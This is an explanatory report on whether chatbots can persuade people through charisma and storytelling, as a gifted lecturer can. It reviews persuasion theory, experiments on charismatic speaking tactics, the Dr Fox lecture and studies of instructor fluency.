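# Whether large language models can persuade people through charisma and storytelling as a gifted lecturer can

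## What the question asks and how persuasion is measured

Persuasion is a change in a person's attitudes that results from a communication, such as a speech, an article or a conversation. In psychology, an attitude is a general evaluation of a person, an object or an issue, that is, how far someone is for or against it. Both definitions come from Petty and Cacioppo's *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). It opens with New Year's Day 1986, when Ronald Reagan spoke of peace on Soviet television and Mikhail Gorbachev did the same on American television. The example raises the question of whether the success of the messages would depend on their substance or on the bearing of the two men.

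Some lecturers, preachers and politicians hold an audience's attention and win belief, occasionally devotion, in a way that a transcript of their words doesn't explain. For example, an actor posing as a "Dr Fox" once earned good marks from an audience of professionals for a lecture with almost no content. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, this puzzle has also applied to computer programs that hold conversations. This report asks whether such programs can persuade people through charisma and storytelling, as a gifted lecturer can.

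### Four claims in one question

To say that a lecturer persuades an audience in this way is to make four claims at once:

1. Listeners change their beliefs.
2. They do so because of the speaker's manner, and not only because of the content.
3. They become attached to the speaker.
4. One speaker reaches many people.

A great lecturer may do all of this in one evening, so in ordinary talk nobody bothers to separate the claims. With AI they are easy to separate. A chatbot that recites forty statistics about nuclear power might change many minds without being charming. A companion app might be adored by its users without changing their opinions about anything else. Reach also differs in kind, because a lecturer gives everyone the same talk, in a hall or on a recording that can't answer a viewer's objection, while a chatbot holds many separate conversations at once.

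So an AI could match the lecturer on one claim but not on another, and each claim needs its own evidence.

### What a chatbot is

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It writes by adding one likely word at a time. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024) traces how LLMs grew from basic text continuation into systems that can produce messages fitted to a particular reader. As a chatbot, an LLM answers a person turn by turn.

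A language model's answers depend on its prompt and its post-training. A prompt is the written instructions that someone gives the model before or during a conversation, such as to argue for a higher minimum wage using stories. Post-training is any training after the first, general stage, and it affects behavior such as how polite the model is, how long its answers are, and how readily it agrees.

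Both matter here because they let researchers adjust a chatbot's manner. A researcher can make a chatbot warmer by rewriting a paragraph of instructions and running the same model again, but would have to find or coach a warmer lecturer. Manner covers less in text than on a stage. It includes word choice, apparent confidence, warmth, fluency and whether the chatbot tells a story or makes a list.

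### Two routes to a changed mind

By the 1970s, experiments on persuasion had produced conflicting results. An expert source, for instance, increased agreement in some, made no difference in others and reduced it in a few. Petty and Cacioppo proposed that the effect depends on how much the listener is thinking. They called careful thought about the information relevant to an issue "elaboration", and their theory the elaboration likelihood model.

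The elaboration likelihood model describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, a listener weighs the arguments, compares them with what he or she already knows, and forms an overall view. On the peripheral route, the listener relies on cues such as the speaker's likeability, apparent expertise, confidence or number of arguments, without weighing the arguments themselves. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, an overview of the theory and its critics, gives the example of jurors who cannot follow technical testimony and instead judge the witness by credentials or confidence.

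The central route requires both motivation and ability. Someone who cares a great deal about a medical decision but can't follow the biology may trust the doctor's title instead. People who take the central route can still reason badly, because they can think hard and be biased. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and most listening presumably falls between them.

In the classic demonstration, *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981), 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri listened to a tape arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam. The same man read every version. Half the students were told that the talk was based on a report by a high-school class, and half that the report came from a commission led by a Princeton professor. Half heard strong arguments, with statistics, and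 half heard weak ones, such as the story of a friend who took the exam and now had a prestigious job. Finally, half believed the exam might start the following year, and half believed it was ten years away, too late to affect them.

The Princeton label significantly increased agreement when the exam was ten years off but made no significant difference when it was a year off. The quality of the arguments mattered more when the exam was closer.

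Petty and colleagues gave every version eight arguments because a listener can be swayed by the number of arguments without assessing any of them. In *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) describe this shortcut, under which long messages persuade better than short ones. They cite an experiment in which people who seemed to be relying on such rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three. A chatbot that produces many facts could therefore persuade a user who weighs them, but the user might simply be impressed by how many there are, and counting the facts can't show which happened.

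The same experiment shows how hard it is to separate manner from content. Students rated how qualified the speaker was on an 11-point scale, and his arguments affected the rating more than his credentials did. The Princeton label raised the average from 5.7 to 6.8, while strong arguments raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. The source also influences how people respond to the content. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* cites a study of a fictitious energy drink in which the source and the content of a recommendation interacted, even though few readers can have had much at stake. This result is hard to square with the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts that people with little at stake respond mostly to cues.

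#### How long each kind of change should last

Petty and Cacioppo expected attitudes formed by weighing arguments to last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better than attitudes formed from cues. They reasoned that a person who weighs arguments returns to the topic in memory repeatedly and ties each new point to older knowledge, while a person who follows a cue may link the cue to the topic only once. They allowed that cues could also produce lasting attitudes, but only with more repetition, roughly the kind that advertisers and political campaigns buy.

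In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message Cues*, Chaiken (1980) tested a closely related theory. Students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview in which an administrator either praised or insulted undergraduates and then gave two or six arguments, either for sleeping less or for changing the academic calendar. Some students expected to discuss the same topic later, while others expected to discuss a different one. About ten days later, a caller who claimed to be running a campus survey asked for their opinions again.

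Students who did not expect to discuss the topic and had read the likeable administrator's message at first moved 2.59 points on a 15-point scale, but only 1.65 points of that change remained by the phone call. The change held fairly steady among students who did expect a discussion. This fits the prediction, but the evidence is weaker than its fame suggests, because the follow-up came after only ten days and the initial differences in what persuaded the two groups were statistically weak.

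Attempts to replicate a related result have had mixed success. The model predicts that argument quality should matter most to people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, describes a project with 2,365 participants that found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones but did not reliably find the predicted difference between people. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* later reported a replication with a revised design and 1,219 participants at nine sites, which did find the difference, though it was much smaller than in the original research.

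Critics also say the theory is too flexible. Researchers often infer that people were thinking hard from the fact that argument quality affected them, which is close to circular. A rival account holds that there is only one process, applied to easy or difficult evidence. However, Simply Psychology cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects that broadly supported the theory's central prediction. The two routes are probably best used as terms for describing persuasion and as a reason to check whether a change lasts, without treating a lasting change as proof that somebody weighed the arguments.

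In this theory, a speaker's manner can act as a cue, but it can also make people pay attention, and persuasion then depends on the quality of the arguments. Holding the audience's attention should therefore help a lecturer who has a good case, but it might hurt one whose case is bad.

### Measuring persuasion

Asking people whether a speech persuaded them is unreliable, because they may not know or may already have held the view. The standard method is a randomised experiment. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, describes a good example, run between December 2024 and May 2025. Adults in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with statements on a political issue from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for a set position or to join a control group that had no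 persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone rated the statements again.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversation starts. The control group's ratings reflect any change that would have happened anyway, such as people answering a little differently the second time. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end, in percentage points (pp).

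Take an invented example. Two hundred people rate the statement "The city should charge cars to enter the centre", and both groups of 100 start with an average of 40. At the end the control group averages 42 and the chatbot group 52:

persuasive effect = 52 − 42 = 10 pp

The chatbot group rose by 12 points, but 2 of those would have come without the chatbot.

The precision of that 10 pp estimate depends on the sample size. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points and each group has 100 people, the standard error of the difference is 30 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 4.2 pp. The 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly 2 to 18 pp, which is too wide to be much use for comparing one chatbot with another. With 2,500 people in each group, it narrows to between about 8 and 12 pp, which is why studies in this field use very large samples. Adjusting for people's first ratings,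 as Hackenburg and colleagues did, makes the estimate more precise still.

It is tempting to read 10 pp as "10% of people changed sides". It doesn't mean that. Suppose the 100 people in the chatbot group would have averaged 42 without the conversation, and count anyone above 50 as a supporter of the charge. Here are three ways to reach an average of 52:

| What the conversation did | Average shift | People who changed sides |
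|---|---|---|
| Moved all 100 people from 42 to 52 | 10 pp | 100 |
| Moved 60 people from 20 to 30, and 40 people from 75 to 85 | 10 pp | 0 |
| Moved 20 people from 20 to 70; left 40 people at 20 and 40 at 75 | 10 pp | 20 |

The average is the same each time. It would also be the same if ten people moved from 0 to 100 and everyone else stayed put, and in that unusual case the two numbers would agree. To find out how many people changed sides, a researcher has to compare the share of supporters in each group, and even that gives only the net change, since some people may have switched the other way.

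Percentages also cause confusion, because a relative increase can sound larger than the same change expressed in points. If a new prompt raises an effect from 10 to 12 percentage points, it is "20% more persuasive", and it moves the average person 2 more points on a 100-point scale.

Researchers contact the same people again to see whether a change lasts, as Hackenburg and colleagues did after one month. If the groups in the invented example averaged 47 and 42 at that point, the effect would be 5 percentage points, half of what it was.

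This design tests whether beliefs change. To test whether *manner* changed them, researchers also have to vary the manner at random. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their chatbots one of eight sets of instructions, including one to tell stories and another to supply facts and evidence. But a chatbot that uses its turns to tell a story has less room for statistics, so the content changes along with the manner. A cleaner test would keep the content fixed and vary only the delivery.

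### Attitude, behaviour, learning and loyalty

A rating from 0 to 100 measures a person's attitude, which is a separate outcome from what they do. In the early 1970s, some psychologists doubted so strongly that attitudes predicted behaviour that they considered giving up the concept of attitudes. Later research found conditions under which attitudes do predict behaviour, but a person can agree more with a charity's aims without giving it money. Studies of LLMs often measure something between attitudes and behaviour. Rogiers and colleagues list intentions to act among the usual outcomes, along with engagement and how effective people think a message is, though readers can think a message is very effective without being persuaded by it.

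A judgment of learning is a person's own estimate of how much they have learned. Lecture audiences and chatbot users can both give one easily, and Hackenburg and colleagues collected such estimates. Only a test can show whether the person learned anything, and a smooth explanation may well raise the estimate more than the test score.

Loyalty concerns the speaker rather than the topic. Admiring a speaker can be almost unrelated to agreeing with them. When Petty and colleagues had their students rate the voice on the tape, the ratings had a correlation of 0.04 with agreement with the message. Liking does affect other judgments, and Chaiken's readers thought the friendly administrator was more expert and more sincere than the rude one. But a favorable rating after one transcript is much weaker than loyalty. Loyal people come back, defend the speaker against critics, or take the speaker's word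 on a subject they have never discussed, and a nine-minute conversation gives them little chance to do any of that.

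## Charisma: from Weber's sociology to taught speaking tactics, 1922–2022

Charisma is the usual word for what a gifted lecturer's talk loses in a transcript. The German sociologist Max Weber brought the term into social science in *Economy and Society*, published in 1922, two years after his death. Weber wanted to know why people obey. Some obey out of custom, as subjects obey a hereditary king, and others because of rules, as taxpayers obey an inspector they have never met. Under charismatic authority, which needs neither custom nor rules, followers obey a prophet or a war leader because they believe this particular person has "supernatural, superhuman, or at least specifically exceptional powers or qualities".

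This kind of authority lasts only as long as people believe in the leader. A war leader who keeps losing can lose his authority because, unlike a king, he does not hold it under rules of succession. As Noema's *The Secret History And Strange Future Of Charisma* recounts, Weber thought people turn to such figures in a crisis, when they lose faith in traditional and rational institutions. In time the excitement fades and bureaucracy takes over again.

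Weber's idea has been very influential but is hard to test. In *Charisma*, Antonakis, Bastardoz and colleagues (2016) reviewed the research since Weber and complained that hardly anyone had explained what the "gift" consists of. Many writers defined charisma by its effects. For example, the psychologist Robert House, whose 1977 theory brought the subject into the study of organisations, described leaders who have "profound and extraordinary effects on followers". If charisma means having such effects, charismatic speakers move audiences by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

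The same problem affects measurement. For decades researchers mostly asked followers to rate their leaders on a questionnaire, then checked whether the highly rated leaders did better. But Tur, Harstad and Antonakis (2021) point out in *Effect of Charismatic Signaling in Social Media Settings* that people rate a leader more highly when they know the leader has succeeded. A football manager probably seems more inspiring the week after winning the league. Ratings of a famous lecturer would be suspect for the same reason.

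### Charisma as a signal

In a 2016 review, Antonakis and colleagues proposed defining charisma as "values-based, symbolic, and emotion-laden leader signaling". A signal here is a visible act meant partly to communicate. Charismatic speakers appeal to right and wrong, use images and symbols, and show feeling.

Antonakis and two other co-authors had earlier defined charisma as a form of influence. The new definition leaves influence out because influence is a result, so a speaker can be charismatic and influence nobody. Whether the signals work depends on the audience, and listeners who reject a speaker's values may loathe someone whom others adore. The new definition lets researchers have one group of people count the signals in a speech while another group measures what listeners do afterwards.

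According to the review, listeners use these signals to guess at qualities they can't observe, such as competence or courage, and they give a charismatic leader the benefit of the doubt when past performance or present circumstances are unclear. Charisma should therefore matter less for a surgeon with published survival rates than for a pundit who forecasts the next decade. Judging a speaker by these signals is close to the peripheral route of the elaboration likelihood model.

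Economists object that stirring words take no effort to say, so if anyone can say them, they reveal nothing about the speaker and sensible listeners should ignore them. Tur and colleagues reply that the words are harder to produce than they look, because a good metaphor requires verbal skill and knowledge of the topic and the audience. Akstinaite, Jensen and colleagues tested this idea in *Charisma is a costly signal* (2024) on 1,998 members of the public, 134 public service leaders and 41 US presidents, and found that people who scored higher on intelligence also produced more charismatic signals.

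That is a decent reply for human speakers, although it is weaker if the speaker hired a speechwriter. It doesn't apply to a large language model, which can write a hundred metaphors for anyone who asks. Listeners can therefore infer very little from the metaphors about the competence or sincerity of whoever is behind the chatbot, though they might still respond to the metaphors out of habit.

### The twelve tactics

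Researchers who wanted to count signals needed a list. The one in widest use comes from Antonakis and his co-authors, who call its items charismatic leadership tactics. Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues (2021), in *Just Words?*, give nine verbal and three non-verbal tactics, with the effect that each is supposed to have:

| Tactic | Supposed effect on a listener | Survives in written text? |
|---|---|---|
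| Metaphor | Simplifies the message and makes it easier to recall | Yes |
| Rhetorical question | Creates suspense and directs attention to the answer | Yes |
| Story or anecdote | Prompts mental images, helps memory and points to a moral | Yes |
| Contrast | Separates what people should do from what they shouldn't | Yes |
| Three-part list | Gives an impression of completeness or sufficient proof | Yes |
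| Moral conviction | Directs attention to doing what is right | Yes |
| Expressing what the group feels | Makes the speaker seem similar to the listeners | Yes |
| High and ambitious goals | Makes listeners feel competent and focuses their effort | Yes |
| Confidence that the goals are achievable | Strengthens listeners' belief that they can succeed | Yes |
| Body gestures | Reinforce the words and show the speaker's emotion | No |
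| Facial expressions | Reinforce the words and show the speaker's emotion | No |
| Animated voice | Reinforces the words and shows the speaker's emotion | No, though synthetic speech can restore it |

So a chatbot that only writes still has nine of the twelve available.

Here is a dull sentence from an imaginary lecture to hospital staff: "Regular handwashing reduces the number of infections." With a rhetorical question, a metaphor and a contrast, it becomes: "What is the best medicine in this hospital? You won't find it in the pharmacy. You'll find it at the sink, where clean hands stop infections before they start."

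The second version is easier to remember, but it also adds a claim, since the original did not rank handwashing above drugs. Anyone testing the effect of manner alone has to watch for such changes in content.

The middle column of the table is mostly theory. Experimenters have usually added many tactics to a speech at once, so their results can't separate the effects of metaphors, lists and stories, though storytelling has also been studied in its own experiments.

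### Teaching people to be charismatic

If charisma consists of tactics, people should be able to learn it. In *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti (2011) tried to teach it to two groups of working adults. They randomly assigned 34 middle managers to a workshop on the tactics or to a waiting list for it. More than 300 colleagues rated the managers' charisma before the workshop and again three months after it. The researchers also filmed 41 MBA students giving a speech, trained them, and filmed them giving the speech again six weeks later. A separate panel of 135 people rated the recordings.

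Training raised ratings of charisma by an average of 0.62 standard deviations across the two studies. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average trained speaker would be rated more charismatic than about 73% of untrained speakers. The evidence from the managers is stronger in one respect, because only their study had a control group. The MBA students might have improved simply because it was their second attempt. To allow for that, the researchers also measured the students' general communication skill, which the training was not meant to change, and adjusted for it.

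The MBA speeches with more tactics earned higher ratings for trust, competence and influence, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. The magazine also warns that beginners who overuse the tactics can parody themselves, with pantomime gestures and excruciating metaphors. When Tur and colleagues later reanalysed the recordings, they found that only the verbal tactics significantly predicted all the outcomes. This is mildly encouraging for a program that can only write, but the raters had seen and heard every speaker, so the study didn't test whether the tactics work in text alone.

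FORRT's *Can Charisma Be Taught?* records mixed results from a replication by Klüser and colleagues (2026). Training again increased the use of the tactics, and speakers who used them generally got better evaluations, but not on every measure.

These outcomes are all opinions about the speaker, so they show that people can learn to seem charismatic, but not that they can learn to change what an audience believes or does.

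### A speech that raised output

The best-known evidence on behaviour comes from a fundraising campaign for Birmingham Children's Hospital in November 2013. Antonakis and colleagues hired temporary workers to stuff envelopes at home, without telling them that the job was also an experiment. Before the workers left with their materials, a professional actor gave each group a five-minute speech about why the work mattered.

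Some groups heard a standard speech, which used 16 verbal tactics in 41 sentences. Others heard a charismatic speech with the same number of words and much the same information, but with 44 tactics in 48 sentences. The standard speech was already respectable rhetoric, so the experiment compared a good speech with a better one. Everyone received a fixed £28.40. A third set of groups heard the standard speech and could also earn 12p for each envelope beyond 220.

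The 35 workers who heard the standard speech on a fixed wage returned an average of 231 envelopes. The 41 who heard the charismatic speech averaged 271, or 17% more. The bonus raised output to 278, or 20% more, but those workers cost more, at £37.20 each. The charismatic speech reduced the cost per letter from 12.3p to 10.5p, and checks on a few envelopes from each worker found no loss of quality.

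Seventeen per cent is a large effect for five minutes of talk, but the estimate is imprecise. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 78 extra envelopes, or 1% to 34%. When the researchers allowed for workers in the same session affecting one another, the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

It is also unclear why the speech worked. About 300 people recruited online each watched one of the two speeches on video. The charismatic version was rated as more charismatic, but it didn't make the work seem more meaningful or stir different emotions. These results fit poorly with a theory in which charisma works through values and feeling.

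#### Watching alone and watching together

In the laboratory, the same researchers used a cooperation game. Each of four players gets 20 points per round and decides how many to put into a common pool. Each player then receives 0.4 points for every point in the pool. If all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 points rather than 20. But players get back only 0.4 of each point they contribute, so a selfish player contributes nothing. Before the first of ten rounds, students in Lausanne watched an actor urge them to contribute, in either a charismatic or a plain style.

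| How students watched the speech | Average contribution after plain speech | Average contribution after charismatic speech |
|---|---|---|
| Alone at a screen | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| Alone, with contributions also earning money for a children's hospital | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| Together and in silence, with the same hospital donations | 13.6 | 16.1 |

Only the students who watched together showed a statistically significant effect of charisma, an increase of about 19%. Antonakis and colleagues suggest that a charismatic speech builds a shared identity that helps a group keep cooperating. They are right to be cautious, because the direct test of whether charisma had a bigger effect on students who watched together than on those who watched alone gave p-values around 0.10, and the researchers ran the experiments at different times.

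If they are right, though, it matters a good deal for chatbots, because people in a lecture hall can see one another listening, while a chatbot user usually reads alone. The evidence on written charisma is mixed. In a separate study, Antonakis and colleagues added charismatic tactics to messages that students had written to encourage contributions, and this made no difference to contributions. But they also cite an experiment by Fest and colleagues in which a short charismatic text increased the effort of online workers.

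#### Other audiences and other pay

Meslec, Curseu and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of charismatic leadership and rewards on individual performance*, tried to reproduce the Birmingham result with speeches on video. Among 118 participants, performance pay raised effort but charisma did not. In a second study, with 274 people and a charity whose beneficiaries shared the workers' culture and values, charisma did raise effort. The cultural match may be the reason, as the signalling theory would predict, but the larger sample also made a small effect easier to detect.

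Culture could affect the tactics as well as the cause. Most Americans wouldn't understand a cricket metaphor, and a show of moral passion may delight one audience but embarrass another. Antonakis and colleagues cite a meta-analysis with data from five countries that found a moderate overall effect of charisma, so the effect is probably not limited to Birmingham or Lausanne. But an average effect across countries doesn't mean one speech would work equally well in all of them.

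The effect of a charismatic speech also depends on how listeners are paid. In an experiment described in the University of Lausanne's *Leadership and decision-making series*, people counted the 1s in tables of digits. They could choose short tables, or tables twice as long that earned 7.5 times as much for charity. A charismatic speech led people on a fixed wage to do more of the long tables. People paid per table chose the short ones whichever speech they had heard.

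### TED talks and tweets

Managers and employers have some authority over their audiences, but people watching a lecture online can stop at any time. To study charisma without that authority, Tur and colleagues took a random sample of 240 talks from TED, an organisation that publishes short lectures by invited speakers. Three trained coders marked the nine verbal tactics in each transcript. Because the coders worked from text, the speakers' looks and voices couldn't influence their coding.

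Talks with ten more tactics had about 21% more views, after adjustment for the speaker's fame and attractiveness, the topic, the length of the talk and many other factors. Viewers also labelled such talks "inspiring" more often. Gestures made no detectable difference. Speakers one standard deviation above average in attractiveness had 73% more views than speakers one standard deviation below average. The same comparison for verbal tactics gave a difference of 164%.

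The researchers also studied 2,964 tweets by 30 chief executives and 30 members of the US Congress. The average number of tactics an author used per tweet predicted how often people shared their tweets, but the number in a particular tweet did not. Authors one standard deviation above the mean on this measure got about 65% more retweets per tweet.

Tur and colleagues suggest that one tweet may be too short to move anybody, and nearly three-quarters of the tweets contained no tactic. Alternatively, authors who use many metaphors and contrasts may be better writers or more interesting people, and their readers may respond to that. Nobody assigned speakers or authors to use more tactics, so the data can't show which explanation is right. The TED result has the same weakness, since a lecturer with a better idea may also find better metaphors for it. Views are also a weak measure of persuasion,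 because people can watch a talk and disagree with all of it.

### Programs that detect and produce the tactics

Coding speeches by hand is slow, so researchers began to automate it. By 2019 a program trained on the coded TED sentences could score the tweeters roughly as human coders did. In *Harnessing Large Language Models*, Saeid, Neubürger and colleagues (2024) trained BERT to recognise each of the nine verbal tactics and reported an accuracy of 98.96%. BERT is an older kind of language model that classifies text and doesn't hold conversations.

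That figure overstates the program's accuracy. Most of the roughly 125,000 sentences in the data came from ChatGPT, which the researchers had asked for thousands of examples of each tactic, and the test sentences came from the same collection as the training sentences. Tactics are harder to identify in real speech. When human coders marked the TED transcripts, any two of them agreed on only 80% to 83% of their decisions, partly by chance, and a program can't be 99% right about something on which trained people disagree that often.

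Still, the work shows that the verbal part of charisma is regular enough for a machine to recognise. The training data also show, incidentally, that a chatbot could already write charismatic sentences on request, but not whether those sentences would move anyone.

Some experimenters have since tested such language on people. CORDIS's *AI in the Lead?*, a European Commission report on a project that ran from 2022 to 2024, describes chatbots built to lead people through tasks in a charismatic or a supportive style. The more than 1,500 participants perceived the charismatic chatbot as charismatic, but its effects on their motivation and performance were mixed. For the master's thesis *Perceiving Charisma Through Avatars and Humans*, vom Kolke (2025) showed 137 people a charismatic or a neutral speech by a human or an AI-generated avatar, and they rated the human as more charismatic and more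 trustworthy. These experiments measured motivation, performance and impressions of the speaker, so they don't show whether a charismatic chatbot can change someone's mind about an issue.

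## The Doctor Fox lecture and the study of fluent, confident speakers, 1973–2020

The two speeches in the Birmingham envelope experiment gave workers much the same information in different styles. Forty years earlier, the researchers Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly had removed nearly all the meaning from a lecture but kept its style, to see whether experienced educators would still be satisfied that they had learned something.

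The researchers hired Michael Fox, an actor who had played a vet in the detective series *Columbo*. He knew nothing about game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. His source was a five-page *Scientific American* article for lay readers. The researchers wanted "double talk, neologisms, non sequiturs, and contradictory statements" (quoted by the blog Farnam Street), mixed with jokes and references to unrelated topics. Fox had only a day to prepare, as Improbable Research's *The Legendary Dr Fox Lecture* (2011) recounts. Ware rehearsed with him for hours and found it hard to stop him from making sense, according to Reto Schneider's *The Mad Science Book*.

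The lecture took place at a conference on medical education at Lake Tahoe. The organisers introduced the speaker as Dr Myron L. Fox of the Albert Einstein School of Medicine, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. He spoke for an hour on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", then took questions for half an hour without answering them. Eleven people saw the lecture at the conference, and the researchers later showed a recording to 11 mental health educators and to 33 educators and administrators on a graduate course, bringing the total to 55.

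About nine in ten of the live audience said Fox had organised his material well, made it interesting and given enough examples. All of them said he had stimulated their thinking. The groups who saw the recording responded similarly, and at least one person claimed to have read Fox's publications. *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (Armstrong, 1980) reports that nobody in the three audiences realised the lecture was nonsense. Naftulin and his co-authors concluded in 1973 that students who are satisfied with a lecture may have little more than an "illusion of having learned".

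### What the lecture didn't test

The Doctor Fox experiment is weaker evidence than the anecdote suggests. It had no control group, so nobody knows how the same people would have rated a sensible lecture by Fox, or the same nonsense delivered in a monotone. Fox's false title and association with a well-known medical school may also have impressed listeners as much as his delivery did.

The questionnaire was also a poor tool, because it asked yes-or-no questions and people tend to answer yes to those whatever the content. In the forum thread *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, a reader of the original paper points out that listeners could fairly answer yes to most of the questions even if the talk was nonsense. Fox did seem interested in his subject, and he may have given plenty of examples. Some listeners may also have been more baffled than their ratings suggest, since one wrote that the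 presentation was too intellectual.

Above all, the researchers didn't test what listeners had learned, or even ask them whether they had learned anything. Ware and Williams (1974), in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, concede that without such measures nobody can know whether there was an illusion of learning. The original researchers also didn't compare listeners' opinions before and after the talk, so their study can't show that Fox persuaded anyone.

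The study remained famous despite these problems. *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect'*, a news article in Education Week (Kurtz, 2014), describes a survey of authors who had cited the 1973 paper. Five of the 48 who replied had watched the film.

### Lively delivery and test scores

Ware and Williams ran a much better experiment in the autumn of 1973. They filmed the same actor giving six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. The lectures covered 26, 14 or 4 substantive points, and in those with fewer points Fox filled the time with unrelated examples, short stories and circular remarks. At each level of content he gave one lecture with enthusiasm, humour and warmth, and one flatly.

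At Southern Illinois University, 207 students each watched one of the six lectures. Nobody introduced the lecturer this time. The students then rated the lecture and took a 26-question multiple-choice test.

| Points in the lecture | Test score, lively | Test score, flat | Rating, lively | Rating, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 58.0 | 48.7 |
| 14 | 10.9 | 7.7 | 59.1 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 8.4 | 53.9 | 34.4 |

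The ratings support the original worry. When Fox was lively, students rated a lecture covering 4 points about as highly as one covering 26, and the small differences weren't statistically significant. When he was flat, they rated the lecture covering 26 points clearly higher.

But lively delivery also raised test scores, by an average of 2.4 questions out of 26. Students who heard a lively lecture covering four points scored as well as students who heard a flat one covering 26. That score is suspiciously high for a lecture with so little content. Ware and Williams acknowledged that a lively lecturer might make students try harder on the test without teaching them more. Nobody took the test without seeing a lecture, so it is also unclear how many of those 9.5 correct answers came from guessing or prior knowledge.

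Other experiments had mixed results on learning. *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors* (Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, 2016) reviews three from the 1970s in which expressive lecturers earned better ratings but not significantly better test scores. It also cites two, from 1966 and 1977, in which scores did rise. In another experiment, an enthusiastic lecturer who often used the blackboard raised quiz scores only among students who believed he was inexperienced.

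The effect on ratings is more robust. In the dissertation *The effects of teacher expressiveness, physical attractiveness and self-disclosure*, Naumann showed 200 students one of eight videotapes with the same content and confirmed that expressiveness strongly affected ratings.

Students' incentives to learn may explain some of the disagreement. In *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*, Marsh and Ware looked separately at students with and without such an incentive. With an incentive, as in a real course, students who saw an expressive lecturer gave higher ratings only for enthusiasm, which is reasonable. Content affected their exam results and their ratings of the lecturer's knowledge. Without an incentive, expressiveness affected exam results and every rating more than content did.

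That is roughly what the elaboration likelihood model predicts, since people with little at stake should rely more on cues such as a speaker's confidence. It also makes the Lake Tahoe audience look less foolish, because they were not going to be tested on game theory.

### Enjoying a lecture and learning from it

Forty years after the original study, Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the film to university students. As Kurtz describes, they dropped the introduction that presented Fox as a world expert, replaced the yes-or-no answers with six-point scales, and turned positive questions into negative ones. They warned some students about the habit of agreeing with any statement on a form. They even showed the lecture to a class of graduate students who had studied game theory. The students still rated Fox favourably.

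Peer and Babad then asked the students whether they had learned anything from the lecture, a question the 1973 form had left out. Almost all said no, however the researchers worded the question. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, conclude that students enjoyed the lecture but were not seduced into believing they had learned. FORRT records the replication as mixed because it reproduced the favourable ratings but not the illusion of learning.

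This is good evidence that an audience can enjoy a speaker and know that the talk was empty, but it doesn't quite settle what the first audiences thought. Nobody asked them in 1973 whether they had learned anything, and people who enjoy a talk may not consider that until a researcher asks. Outside experiments, people rarely face that question after a lecture.

### Polished and hesitant lecturers

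An empty lecture is an extreme case. Shana Carpenter and her colleagues studied how delivery matters when a lecture has something to teach. They kept the words the same and varied only how smoothly the lecturer delivered them, a quality they call instructor fluency.

In their first experiment, published in 2013, students watched a video about a minute long. In one version, the lecturer faced the camera and explained a scientific concept confidently without notes. In the other, she hunched over a desk, read from notes, stumbled over words and paused awkwardly. Immediately afterward, students predicted how much they would remember, a measure called a judgment of learning. They also rated the lecturer 4.2 out of 5 in the fluent version and 1.5 in the hesitant one.

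Students who saw the fluent version and those who saw the hesitant version remembered similar amounts. The fluent group had predicted they would recall about twice as much as they did, while the hesitant group's predictions were about right.

Because a one-minute talk with ten simple ideas is not much like a real lecture, Carpenter and her colleagues used a 22-minute presentation in their 2016 study. It covered signal detection theory, which deals with how people tell a real signal from noise. Students saw animated slides and heard the lecturer without seeing her. She spoke either smoothly or with stumbles, "ums" and sentences that trailed off. Across three experiments, 263 students (after exclusions) took a test immediately, ten minutes later or a day later.

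| Time of test | Delivery | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight afterwards | Fluent | 62% | 66% |
| Straight afterwards | Hesitant | 62% | 65% |
| After 10 minutes | Fluent | 44% | 56% |
| After 10 minutes | Hesitant | 48% | 62% |
| After one day | Fluent | 63% | 60% |
| After one day | Hesitant | 57% | 52% |

Students again rated the fluent lecturer higher, but this time fluency didn't significantly change the scores they expected and had no consistent effect on their actual scores. The only statistically significant difference in actual scores was the eight-point advantage after a day.

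The illusion reappeared in a subgroup of the one-day experiment. Carpenter and colleagues asked students what they had based their predictions on, and most cited the difficulty of the material or their own ability to learn. Among those who cited the lecturer, students were overconfident only if they had heard the fluent version rather than the hesitant one. The finding is plausible but shaky, since only 12 students in the fluent group had relied heavily on the lecturer.

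The result also depended on how the researchers asked students about their learning. In the same experiment, students who heard the fluent lecturer rated their own learning higher (3.32 against 2.77 out of 5), but they did not predict significantly higher scores for themselves.

Carpenter and different colleagues tried again in 2018 with a 31-minute video. In the fluent version, the lecturer gestured, moved about and varied her voice, and in the other she read from notes in a monotone. This time students who saw the fluent version believed they had learned more, but their test scores were no better, either immediately or a day later.

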